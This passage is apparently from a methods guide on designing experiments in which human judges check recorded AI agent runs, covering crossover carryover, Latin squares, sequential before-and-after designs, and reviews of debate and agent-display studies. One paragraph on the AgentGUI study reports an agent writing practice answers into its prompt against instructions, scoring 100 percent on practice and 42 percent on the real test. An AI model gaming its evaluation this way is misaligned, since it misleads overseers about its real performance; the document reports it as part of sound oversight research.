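Senn advises never using the two-stage procedure and relying instead on knowledge of the treatment to decide whether carryover is likely. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, Senn concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence against carryover. Dwan and colleagues report that Senn and others see little value in adjusting the treatment effect for estimated carryover, because the adjustment relies on assumptions about how carryover works and makes the estimate less precise. Dwan and colleagues also ask researchers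 to say whether they decided in advance to adjust for the period effect.

Researchers can base the length of a drug's washout on its half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. Bland gives a minimum of three half-lives, and Penn State gives an example of five or more. Nobody knows an equivalent figure for a judge's memory of an agent episode, and some effects may not fade at all. Penn State gives the example of educational tests, which can change people permanently because they keep what they learned in the first period.

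Shi and Ye describe a similar problem in an HIV prevention trial. Young women used either a monthly vaginal ring or a daily pill, then switched to the other. Someone used to the ring might find daily pills especially burdensome, and a washout wouldn't necessarily change that. A washout would also have been unethical because it would have left participants without protection.

Penn State's *Crossover Designs* adds that the treatments should relieve the illness without curing it, because the second treatment can't improve a patient the first has cured. Judges may not meet this requirement, since a judge who finds the bug at the first look is much like a cured patient. This is another reason to use a different judge for each condition.

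Some carryover may still be tolerable if the team only wants to know whether a critique helps. Willan and Pater (1986), in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, compared the crossover analysis with an analysis that uses only one treatment per patient. They concluded that carryover often has to be substantial before the second becomes preferable. *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial* gives their threshold. The crossover analysis has more power if carryover, as a proportion of the treatment effect, is less than

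2 − √(2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between a patient's two outcomes. With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold is 1, so differential carryover would have to be as large as the treatment effect itself. In the example with carryovers of 2 and 8 points, it is only 0.6 of the effect. The crossover analysis would therefore be more likely to detect that the critique helps, even though it would put the gain at 7 points instead of 10.

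Bland likewise accepts the crossover analysis of the nicardipine trial (p = 0.045) as evidence that the drug works, but doesn't trust its estimate of how well the drug works. A researcher who needs a reliable estimate should follow Senn's suggestion and repeat the trial with a washout.

Liu and Zhang recommend that researchers explain why they expect the two carryovers to be about equal, and then report how large a difference would overturn their conclusion. The bias formula gives this difference. Suppose the estimated gain is 7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 12. The lower limit would reach zero if λ_B were 4 points below λ_A, meaning that judges did 4 points worse on a second look when the first look included a critique than when it was unaided. The team can then debate whether reliance on critiques could plausibly have that large an effect. If carryover runs the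 other way, because judges remember the critique, the true gain is larger than the estimate and the conclusion stands.

### First looks at the same episode

Discarding the second period weakens a drug trial because the remaining data compare different patients. Those who start on A may be sicker than those who start on B, and nothing in the first period removes that difference.

An oversight experiment can have two judges first read episode 37 unaided and two others first read it with the critique. Comparing the judgments from these first readings alone cancels out the episode's difficulty. If each judge also starts half their episodes under each condition, the first readings are equivalent to the swap described earlier, and differences in general skill cancel out too.

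The earlier example of 12 judges and 100 episodes shows how much this helps. Each judge reads 50 episodes twice, and each episode gets six judges. Three of them start unaided and three start with the critique. The table compares the standard errors of three analyses, using the same variances as before.

| Verdicts used | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Both looks | 2.8 points |
| First looks, with the same episodes under both conditions | 3.6 points |
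| First looks, with different episodes under each condition | 5.9 points |

The last row corresponds to a drug trial's first period. It would apply if all six of an episode's judges started under the same condition.

When the episodes are shared, using only first looks has a lower expected squared error than using both looks if differential carryover exceeds about 4.3 points, as it does in the 6-point example. A team that expects this much carryover would do better to skip second looks and have the judges spend the same time reading new episodes once each, which would give a standard error of 2.9 points.

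The team should still choose its main analysis before seeing the data. The natural estimate of differential carryover is the gain at first looks minus the gain at second looks. If the first-look gain is too high by chance, the carryover estimate will also be too high. A team that switched to first looks because of a high carryover estimate would then be choosing an inflated result, much as in Grizzle's procedure. A team can report both estimates if it said in advance which is the main one.

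Although a first look at an episode involves no memory of that episode, habits from other episodes still carry over, so the schedule also needs to balance the order of conditions within each session.

### A schedule for four judges and eight episodes

The following schedule does this for two conditions. The eight episodes come from eight different tasks, and each judge reads all of them once in each of two sessions, separated by a washout.

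| | Session 1, first half | Session 1, second half | Session 2, first half | Session 2, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1–4 unaided | 5–8 with critique | 1–4 with critique | 5–8 unaided |
| Judge 2 | 1–4 with critique | 5–8 unaided | 1–4 unaided | 5–8 with critique |
| Judge 3 | 5–8 unaided | 1–4 with critique | 5–8 with critique | 1–4 unaided |
| Judge 4 | 5–8 with critique | 1–4 unaided | 5–8 unaided | 1–4 with critique |

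The team assigns judges to the four rows at random and shuffles the four episodes within each half-session. In the first session, two judges read each episode unaided and two read it with the critique. In each pair of judges, one reads the episode in the first half of the session and the other in the second half, so neither fatigue nor practice favours a condition. Each judge rereads each episode in the same half of the second session, which keeps the delay about the same for every episode.

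This produces 64 verdicts from 32 judge-episode pairs, 16 in each sequence. Suppose that in the 16 pairs that start unaided, judges are right 11 times at the first look and 13 times at the second. In the 16 that start with the critique, they are right 13 times at the first look and 12 times at the second. Accuracy changes by +12.5 percentage points in the first group and −6.25 in the second, and half the difference between these changes gives an estimated gain from the critique of 9.4 points. Using only the first looks, the estimate is 13/16 − 11/16, or 12.5 points.

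Eight episodes are far too few to tell these figures apart, or to show that the critique helps at all. A real experiment would repeat the pattern with more episodes in each block and, if possible, more groups of four judges. If the team decides that second looks aren't worth the risk of carryover, it can run only the first session, which is a complete swap by itself.

### Balaam's design

In 1968 Balaam proposed adding two sequences, AA and BB, in which patients receive the same treatment twice. According to the biostatistician Reed, this design allows unbiased estimates of both the treatment effect and carryover. The extra sequences show how much outcomes change at the second measurement when the treatment stays the same. With a true gain of 10 points and carryovers of 2 and 8, the expected accuracies are

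| Sequence | First look | Second look | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| AB | 70 | 82 | +12 |
| BA | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| BB | 80 | 88 | +8 |

Judges in AA and AB both start unaided, so the same carryover affects their second looks. Subtracting the change in AA from the change in AB removes that carryover and leaves the true gain of 10 points. Subtracting the change in BA from the change in BB also gives 10 points. The differential carryover is the difference between the changes in BB and AA, which is 6 points. A period effect would raise all four changes equally, so it would cancel from each comparison.

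The extra sequences make the trial much larger. A contributor to the PharmPK mailing list quotes an example from Penn State's course in which outcomes vary four times as much between patients as within them. Each group needs 190 patients if each patient receives only one treatment, 108 with Balaam's design and 21 with AB/BA.

Balaam's design also assumes that carryover is the same whichever condition comes next, which is doubtful for judges. A judge who has read a critique may benefit a good deal from remembering it when they return to the episode unaided, but little when the same critique is in front of them again. Suppose the second look in BB gains only 1 point instead of 8. Comparing BB with BA then gives a gain of 3 points, and averaging this with the 10 points from AA and AB gives 6.5, which is further from the truth than the 7 points from the plain AB/BA trial.

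The design may still be useful as a check, because a few AA pairs show how much a judge improves just by reading an episode again. AB and BA pairs alone can't separate that improvement from the other effects.

### More than two conditions

A team may also want to compare an unaided judge (A) with judges who have a critique (B), a summary of the agent's steps (C), or both (D). Four conditions have 24 possible orders, but a Latin square uses only four, arranged so that each condition appears once in every row (judge) and once in every column (position in the session).

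The most obvious Latin square shifts each row by one letter: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. It balances position but not carryover. B comes right after A three times and never right after C or D, while A comes right after D three times. If judges learn more from D, where they have both kinds of help, than from A, where they work unaided, that learning will help them in A but not in B.

Williams (1949), in *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments*, showed how to construct squares that avoid this. The Williams square for four conditions has the rows ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Its neighbouring letters are

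- AB, BD and DC in the first row
- BC, CA and AD in the second
- CD, DB and BA in the third
- DA, AC and CB in the fourth

These are the 12 possible ordered pairs of different letters, each appearing once, so each condition immediately follows every other condition exactly once.

The first row of the square is ABDC, and each later row moves every letter in the row above one place forward in the alphabet, with D becoming A. In the first row, A to B is one step forward, B to D is two, and D round to C is three. Because these steps have different lengths, no ordered pair of adjacent letters appears twice in the square. SAS's *The PLAN Procedure* uses the same method for six conditions, with 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4 as the first row.

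In a drug trial, each patient would receive all four treatments in turn. A judge who read one episode four times would remember a lot of it by the end, so it makes more sense to give each judge new episodes in each position. The same four judges and eight episodes are enough for a small example:

| | Episodes 1–2 | Episodes 3–4 | Episodes 5–6 | Episodes 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | D | C |
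| Judge 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Judge 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Judge 4 | D | A | C | B |

All four judges read the episodes in the same order, from left to right. Each episode gets one verdict under each condition, and no judge reads an episode twice. Practice and fatigue affect all four verdicts on an episode about equally, because every judge reaches it at the same point in the session.

Habits can still carry over from one column to the next, and the Williams square reduces the resulting bias without removing it. Suppose working unaided raises accuracy by 2 points in the next column, while each kind of help raises it by 8. Condition A comes first once and follows a kind of help three times, so its average rises by (8 + 8 + 8)/4, or 6 points. Condition B comes first once, follows A once and follows other kinds of help twice, so its average rises by (2 + 8 + 8)/4, or 4.5 points. The estimated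 gain from the critique is then 1.5 points too low. In the simpler Latin square, A's average would still rise by 6 points but B's by only 1.5, so the estimate would be 4.5 points too low.

Because the pairs are balanced, a team can also estimate how much each condition affects the next and adjust for it, as Williams intended. The adjustment assumes that a condition's carryover reaches only the next position and is the same size whichever condition is there.

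With an odd number of conditions, a single Latin square can't balance which condition follows which, and Williams found that researchers need twice as many sequences as conditions. Three conditions require all six possible orders, so the number of judges should be a multiple of six.

For two conditions, Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* gives the four sequences ABBA, BAAB, AABB and BBAA. Across the set, each condition follows itself as often as it follows the other, so both receive the same total carryover from the previous position, and it cancels when the conditions are compared. The sequences would fit the four judges and four pairs of episodes in the last table, with two judges under each condition on every episode. They suit a team that wants a swap but worries that judges will pick up habits from the critiques.

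## Can the unaided judgment simply come first?

A crossover uses both orders because either one can affect the second verdict. The sequential design uses only one order, with both verdicts given in a single sitting. In the running example, the judge reads episode 37 unaided, records a verdict, immediately receives the AI critique, and may then revise. The sequential design is one of the two most common designs for testing reading aids in radiology, and the other uses separate sessions.

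The judge reads each episode only once, which saves a lot of time when episodes are long. If an agent run takes 25 minutes to read and a critique takes 5, a judge can give both verdicts in 30 minutes, compared with about 55 in two separate sessions. The critique can't influence the unaided verdict on that episode, because the judge gives that verdict before seeing the critique, but habits learned from critiques of earlier episodes still can.

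The drawback is that anything else that changes between the two verdicts will look like an effect of the critique.

### What changes besides the aid

| What else changes | What the judge does | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time | Thinks about the episode for longer | Usually too high |
| A second look | Goes back to a step they skimmed | Usually too high |
| Holding back | Puts less effort into the first verdict because a second chance is coming | Too high |
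| Competing with the aid | Puts more effort than usual into the first verdict because a check is coming | Too low |
| Attachment to the first answer | Defends a recorded verdict against a good objection | Too low |

These effects could cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to.

Extra time can also lead to more false objections. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes an experiment in which 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, first without detection software and then with it. They identified 32.2 percent of the cancers without the software and 42.1 percent with it, but the share of cancer-free women they would have recalled also rose, from 16.9 to 23.9 percent. The software's marks could have caused both increases, but so could the extra time spent looking for something wrong.

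A team can also ask judges why they changed a verdict. If a judge rejects a patch on the second verdict because of a bug the critique never mentions, the second look probably partly explains the change. The judge's answer isn't conclusive, since criticism of one function may prompt the judge to reread the next one.

### One sitting or separate sessions

Radiologists have compared the sequential design directly with separate sessions. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* covers two experiments that measured unaided performance both ways. In one, three radiologists looked for lung nodules on the chest X-rays of 200 patients. In the other, 19 readers looked for polyps on colon CT scans of 100 patients. The table gives the results for the 19 readers.

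| | Unaided, separate session | Unaided, just before the aid | With the aid | Change from separate session | Change within one sitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with polyps correctly identified | 46.6% | 48.7% | 52.1% | +5.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Patients without polyps correctly cleared | 92.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% | −2.5 points | −1.3 points |

The paper concludes that the estimated effect of the software is similar in both designs. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, but the sequential estimate of the gain in polyp detection is more than a third smaller. Readers flagged more patients when the software was about to check their work, as they would if they were competing with it, and they don't appear to have held back. The differences are small enough that chance could also explain them.

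The sequential design was much more precise. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the gain in detection ran from 1.5 to 5.4 points, compared with 1.5 to 9.7 for separate sessions. Readers' scores with and without the software correlated at 0.94 in one sitting and 0.71 across sessions. The higher correlation should cut the variance of the paired difference to about a fifth, and it fell to slightly under a quarter.

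Both comparisons used the same aided readings, so they tested only whether the design changes the unaided verdict. Another experiment tested whether the design changes the aided verdict. Five radiologists and three residents looked for lung nodules on 300 chest X-rays, 111 of which contained a nodule. The aid was a processed copy of each X-ray that made the bones less visible. In the first session, each reader saw half the cases unaided and then with the aid, and the other half with the aid from the start. At least a week later, they read the cases again with the halves swapped. After five months, they read all 300 again with the aid from the start.

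| Reading | Area under the ROC curve | Gain over unaided | Median time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.827 | | 22 seconds |
| Aid added after the unaided reading | 0.868 | 0.041 | 34 seconds, including the unaided reading |
| Aid from the start | 0.847 | 0.020 | 23 seconds |
| Aid from the start, five months later | 0.862 | 0.035 | 21 seconds |

The measured gain was twice as large in the sequential design as in the first session with the aid from the start, but the difference wasn't significant. The two readings with the aid from the start also differed from each other by 0.015, even though the readers, cases and aid were the same. So the experiment gives no clear evidence that extra time inflated the sequential result, but with eight readers it can't rule out a modest effect.

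It also helps explain the added precision. A reader's scores with and without the aid had an intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, of 0.90 in one sitting and 0.72 across sessions. The two readings with the aid from the start also agreed at 0.72, so starting afresh changed a reader's scores about as much whether or not the aid was also added. In 14 cases, a reader gave a lesion the maximum score in one aided reading and missed it in another. In a single sitting, a judge mostly keeps the first verdict and adjusts it, so any lapse of attention affects both verdicts and cancels out. But attachment to the first answer also raises the correlation, and then the narrower interval surrounds an estimate of the aid's effect that is too small.

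The sequential design is more reliable for comparing two aids with each other. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read chest X-rays unaided and then with one of two versions of the detection software. A month later they read the same X-rays unaided again and then with the other version. The paper notes that its analysis didn't control statistically for repeated exposure or reading order, which matters when comparing aided with unaided reading. But each version followed an unaided look, so the benefit of a second look should largely cancel when the two versions are compared. An oversight team could compare short critiques with long ones in the same way.

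### Before and after a debate

Experiments on debate often ask judges for an answer before and after they hear the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, such as that homemade masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then answered again. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, the consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

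Over 448 sessions of each kind, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The paper's headline 10-point advantage for debate is the difference between the two final figures. The difference between the changes is smaller, at 8.3 points, because the debate judges started slightly ahead.

Consultancy matters here because it is also a second answer after about 11 minutes of reading and thinking. If extra time alone raised accuracy by 7 points, consultancy should have benefited too, unless bad advice cancelled the benefit. The results by type of session suggest that bad advice did a lot of damage:

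| First answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The judge's answer | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | The judge's answer | 90 | 19% |
| Right | The other answer | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | The other answer | 83 | 75% |

The average change under consultancy is small because large movements in both directions mostly cancel out. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half of the judges who had been right to switch. Consultancy therefore measures the effect of answering again after one-sided advice, which may be quite different from the effect of answering again after quiet rereading. Sessions in which the consultant supported the judge's initial answer are closer to rereading, but judges still switched in 31 of those 225 sessions, 17 times to the right answer and 14 times to the wrong one.

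Rahman and colleagues also ran all the consultancy sessions first, with 68 judges. They then chose 51 of these judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The first answers adjust for how much judges already knew about the claims, but not for how well they weigh arguments. The debate judges were selected partly for that skill and had already practised it in about seven consultancy sessions each. Either the selection or the practice could explain part of the 8.3 points.

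*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving each participant only one session, so nobody could carry anything over from an earlier debate. This design requires many participants, and the paper's five experiments used 507. Participants chose between two statements about a technology they were unlikely to know well, such as nuclear fusion or 3D-printed organs, and then chose again after a debate or consultancy. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy (p = 1.0).

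Debate's advantage is 19 points if we compare how much each group changed, but only 9 if we compare final answers, because the groups were already 10 points apart before either had seen an argument. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and at that size a 9-point gap is just 1.2 standard errors. The case for debate therefore depends on how far people moved from their first answers.

Some of that movement might have happened without a debate. With two options, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy on average, so a group that starts at 41.3 percent through bad luck will tend to rise if its members guess again. Guessing again could explain at most about 9 of the 16 points, and only if everyone did it. A group that answered twice without any arguments would have shown how much of the rise came from guessing again.

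These experiments also offer some evidence on attachment to the first answer. Among Rahman and colleagues' debate judges who were wrong at first, 62 percent of those with low confidence switched to the right answer, compared with 33 percent of those with high confidence. Confident people may be harder to persuade whether or not they have recorded an answer, so this doesn't show that recording one made them more stubborn. In another experiment by Carro and colleagues, participants answered a different question about the same technology after the debate, so they had no earlier answer to defend. Accuracy was 58.4 percent, almost the same as when the question was repeated, but the confidence interval ran from 49 to 67 percent, so attachment could still have had a moderate effect.

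Including a second kind of session was just as useful when the judge was a model. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after both debate (from 85.3 to 78.9 percent) and consultancy (from 84.4 to 76.6 percent), so the decline wasn't specific to debate. The debate result alone would suggest that debate misleads the model. A team with a model judge has little reason to use the sequential design, since the model can start each verdict with an empty context.

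### A first guess and an unaided verdict

The first verdict is a fair baseline only if the judge has done everything they would do without the aid. The main experiment in *Confirmation bias* illustrates the difference between such a verdict and an initial guess. It gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on surgery, two areas of law and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, participants

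1. stated how likely they thought each answer was, before any research
2. read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities
3. researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave final probabilities.

Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to check in step 2, but this didn't significantly change their accuracy.

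Participants initially assigned the correct answer a probability only slightly above 50 percent, and ended up right about 74 percent of the time. *Confirmation bias* also reports on 10 people who researched the same questions without AI help and were right 73 percent of the time. This group was small and not randomly assigned, and its members' scores ranged from 50 to 90 percent, but its results suggest that participants could have improved about as much through research alone. Someone making a simple before-and-after comparison might therefore wrongly attribute much of the improvement to the model.

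In an oversight experiment, the judge should therefore record the first verdict only after reading the whole episode and running their usual checks. If they skim the agent's final message, guess, and then study the steps alongside a critique, the change in accuracy will mostly measure the value of reading the episode.

The same experiment shows why it is hard to get an unaided verdict after the judge has seen the aid. Participants' confidence in the model's answer rose after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing that specifically contradicted the model. They had recorded their own opinions in step 1, but these were usually weak and didn't prevent the rise in confidence. Judges who see a critique before studying an episode may likewise look for evidence that supports it. A sequential experiment won't detect this, because its judges study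 the episode first.

The better design therefore depends on how people will use the critique. If reviewers will form their own view before opening the critique, the sequential design matches that order, and attachment to the first answer is part of the effect the team wants to measure. If the critique will be on the screen from the start, the team needs some judges who see it from the start too.

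### A group that looks twice without help

To separate the critique from the second look, a team can have some judges look twice without any aid. Suppose that both groups judge the same 100 episodes, with these results:

| Group | First verdict right | Second verdict right | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then with critique | 70% | 82% | +12 points |
| Unaided, then unaided again | 70% | 74% | +4 points |

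Judges gained 12 points from a second look with the critique and 4 points from a second look without it, so the estimated gain from the critique is 8 points. The two conditions correspond to the AB and AA sequences of Balaam's design, but without a gap between the two looks.

The second group makes the estimate less precise. Suppose judges with the critique corrected 15 wrong verdicts and spoiled 3 right ones, while judges without it corrected 7 and spoiled 3. The standard errors of the two changes are 4.1 and 3.1 points. If the changes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is √(4.1² + 3.1²), or 5.1 points. The 12-point change with the critique is 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the 8-point gain over the second group is only 1.6. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 8 points, the team would need about 320 episodes in each group. About 90 episodes would be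 enough to detect the uncorrected 12-point change, but that change doesn't measure the critique's effect.

The comparison works only if judges actually reconsider the episode during the second unaided look. A judge who has just finished a long episode and gets nothing new may just confirm the first verdict, which would make the correction too small. The team can ask these judges to spend as long on the second look as others spend with a critique, and to write down the weakest point in the agent's work before answering again.

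Judges also shouldn't know in advance which kind of second look they will get. The software can choose the kind at random after they submit the first verdict, making sure that each episode gets both kinds from different judges. Each judge can then contribute to both groups, so differences in general skill largely cancel out. Anyone who holds back on the first verdict does so equally in both groups. To discourage holding back, the team can end some episodes after the first verdict, or pay a bonus for accuracy on one of the two verdicts, chosen at random.

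Subtracting the second group's change doesn't remove the effect of judges' attachment to their first answer. If judges ignore a third of the good objections because they have already committed to a verdict, the critique will still look less useful than it would be to someone who hadn't recorded one. To measure this, the team can add a third group that has the critique from the start, as in the lung nodule experiment, and compare its accuracy with that of the first group's second verdicts. If the third group were right on 86 percent of episodes and the first group's second verdicts on 82 percent, committing to a verdict first might have lowered accuracy by 4 points. The true reduction could be larger, because the first group also had the benefit of a second look.

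## What have paired studies of people checking agents' work found?

In 2026, several research groups ran experiments in which people checked recorded agent runs under more than one condition. The conditions were different displays of the agent's steps, not critiques. In two of the three main projects, a new display clearly made people faster. Only one project found a significant gain in accuracy, and its questions were about what the agent had done, not whether it had succeeded.

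### Three displays, each with its own tasks

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied the web-browsing agent Magentic-UI, whose standard display lists every step alongside screenshots. After watching people miss errors such as the wrong aquarium prices, they designed three shorter displays:

- Flowchart shows the agent's main actions as connected boxes.
- Citation is a written summary with links to screenshots.
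- Specification lists the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent met, and the assumptions it made.

The researchers prepared these displays by hand. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display also showed a tick for it.

Twelve employees of a large technology company used all three displays to judge completed runs. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a right one. The counts in this table follow from the reported percentages.

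| Display | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The researchers randomised the order of the displays and tasks, but that doesn't separate the effect of a display from the effect of its tasks. One of the wrong outputs shown with Specification claimed that no gym within 200 metres of Tompkins Square Park, in Manhattan, offered classes before 7 am. Many people would doubt that claim whichever display they saw. One of the wrong outputs shown with Flowchart was a link to the wrong version of the dog genome, which looks like any other link.

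The scoring also differed between tasks. Judges could answer that they had insufficient information, and the first author decided before the analysis for which tasks this counted as correct. It was correct for both wrong outputs shown with Citation, but for only one of the two wrong outputs shown with each of the other displays.

Each display had two wrong outputs, so differences between tasks alone could produce a large gap. Suppose the share of people who catch an error varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The difference between two displays, each averaged over two outputs, would have a standard error of 20 points even with unlimited judges. The gap between Flowchart and Specification was 26 points.

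The display may still have caused some of that gap. People who accepted a wrong output often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable, and Flowchart draws attention to the process. But the experiment can't show how much of the gap the display caused.

The same 12 people could have answered this question with the same number of verdicts if the researchers had divided them into three groups of four and rotated the three sets of tasks, so that each set appeared in a different display for each group. But the researchers would have had to make 27 displays by hand instead of nine.

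### Eight tasks balanced over two displays

The researchers' next experiment did balance the tasks. They built a new display around Specification, with links from each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots, and compared it with a copy of Magentic-UI's standard display. Twelve new people judged eight outputs, divided into two sets that each had two right and two wrong outputs. The experiment was a swap, because everyone judged one set with each display, and the researchers balanced the order and the pairing of sets with displays.

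Accuracy was 72.9 percent with the standard display and 77.1 percent with the new one. The effect size was 0.18 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the experiment is compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit.

These percentages correspond to 35 and 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The reported averages for each type of verdict also make it possible to work out where the two extra correct verdicts came from:

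| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right output (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Judges caught the same number of errors with either display. Accuracy differed only because judges using the standard display rejected two correct outputs. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

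The change in confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a right one, so their confidence was some guide to whether the output was right. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed, since some of them marked requirements that the agent had not really met.

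However, the averages for missed errors come from only 11 verdicts per display, and the confidence interval for the effect only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88). Although the tasks were balanced, the 11 errors that people missed with one display may have been in different outputs from the 11 they missed with the other, so the researchers had to use an unpaired effect size.

The new display reduced the average time per task only slightly overall, from 233 seconds to 221. The paper emphasises a larger saving when people correctly identified an error, from 271 seconds to 230, but the interval for that difference includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12 standard deviations). A timer that turned red after five minutes may have reduced the differences by hurrying the slowest people.

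The two experiments compared different displays, so their results don't show that balancing the tasks removed the large differences between displays. The first compared three summaries with one another, while the second compared a new combination with the standard display and never tested Flowchart against Specification. The second also had new participants, a time limit and no "insufficient information" option.

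The agent had changed too, from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Three tasks appeared in both experiments, and on two of them, including the dog genome task, the agent was wrong in the first experiment and right in the second. Reusing a task with a new agent run can therefore change the judge's job from catching an error to accepting correct work.

The second experiment had a balanced design, with the same eight outputs in both displays, so easier tasks can't explain the 4-point difference in accuracy. That difference reflects the displays, the people and chance.

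### HANSEL and a fixed task order

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) tested a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on for its answer. The tool reopens those pages live, with the agent's searches and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts. The baseline display showed the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. People could read the agent's full list of steps in either display.

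Fourteen people checked the same eight recorded episodes, with up to five minutes for each. The agent was right in four episodes and wrong in four. Participants alternated between two displays, HANSEL and a baseline, with one group starting with HANSEL and the other with the baseline. The researchers matched the tasks in pairs, such as two calculations about museum passes, so that everyone checked one task of each type with each display.

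Participants had to submit the correct answer themselves, which is harder than judging whether the agent's answer was right. In one episode, the agent had looked for a cheap apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. Someone who noticed the mistake but didn't find the right apartment would be scored as wrong.

| | Baseline | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time when the submitted answer was correct | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
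| Correct answers, all trials | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 | 19 of 28 |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

After adjusting for the task and the person, Zhang and colleagues estimate that HANSEL saved 43 seconds on correctly answered trials, with a standard error of 10. Leaving out the incorrect trials could have biased this comparison, because the 42 correct baseline trials and 46 correct HANSEL trials don't cover the same mix of people and episodes. But an analysis of all 112 trials gave almost the same saving, 45 seconds. The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.29).

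Everyone did the eight tasks in the same order, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may have introduced learning effects. The fixed order makes it impossible to compare the tasks with one another, because people who were quick on the eighth task may have found it easy or may have had practice by then.

The fixed order does little harm to the comparison between displays, though. On the eighth task, one group used HANSEL and the other used the baseline, and both had already done the same seven tasks. The period effect therefore cancels out if the groups are about the same size. The museum tasks came first and fourth, so people may have learned from the first what to look for in the fourth. This learning effect should roughly cancel too, because one group used HANSEL for the first and the baseline for the fourth, and the other group did the reverse.

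Alternating the displays is a bigger concern than the order of the tasks. After the first task, every baseline trial came right after a HANSEL trial. Someone who had just seen HANSEL highlight a location or a sorting option might then check those things without being prompted, which would make HANSEL look less useful than it is. Or they might find the plain list of links more frustrating and give up sooner, which would make HANSEL look more useful than it is. Shuffling the tasks wouldn't have solved either problem. The researchers could have reduced the switching by giving each person four tasks in a row with one display, or avoided it by using separate groups.

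### AgentGUI and its eight readers

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, tested an interface for following long-running agents. They compared it with the existing dashboard for Hermes, an open-source agent. The agent worked on two research tasks, training a model to classify medical images and improving a prompt for answering medical questions. The researchers recorded two runs of each task so that the results wouldn't depend on a single unusual run.

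Eight people each read one run of each task, one in AgentGUI and the other in the dashboard. Because the two runs came from different tasks, people couldn't use what they remembered from one interface to answer questions in the other. Two people read each run in each interface, and four of the eight started with AgentGUI. Each person answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced.

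People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard (p = 0.023). They answered 93 percent of questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80 percent with the dashboard (p = 0.031).

The questions tested whether people could find and understand information in the record, which is only part of oversight. In one run, the agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions. It then scored 100 percent on the practice questions and 42 percent on the real test. A reader could correctly say which files the agent produced and how long each step took without realising that it had cheated.

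Zhao and colleagues calculated their p-values with a permutation test, which suits small samples because it doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve. It works as follows:

1. For each person, subtract the dashboard result from the AgentGUI result. This gives eight differences.
2. If the interface doesn't matter, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight differences have 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations of signs.
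3. Calculate the average difference for all 256 combinations. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

The smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.008, which occurs only when all eight people differ in the same direction. The p-value was 0.008 for questions about how the agent had spent its time, so all eight people must have answered those faster with AgentGUI. The overall p-value for time was 0.023, or 6 of the 256 combinations, so at least one person must have been slower with AgentGUI overall.

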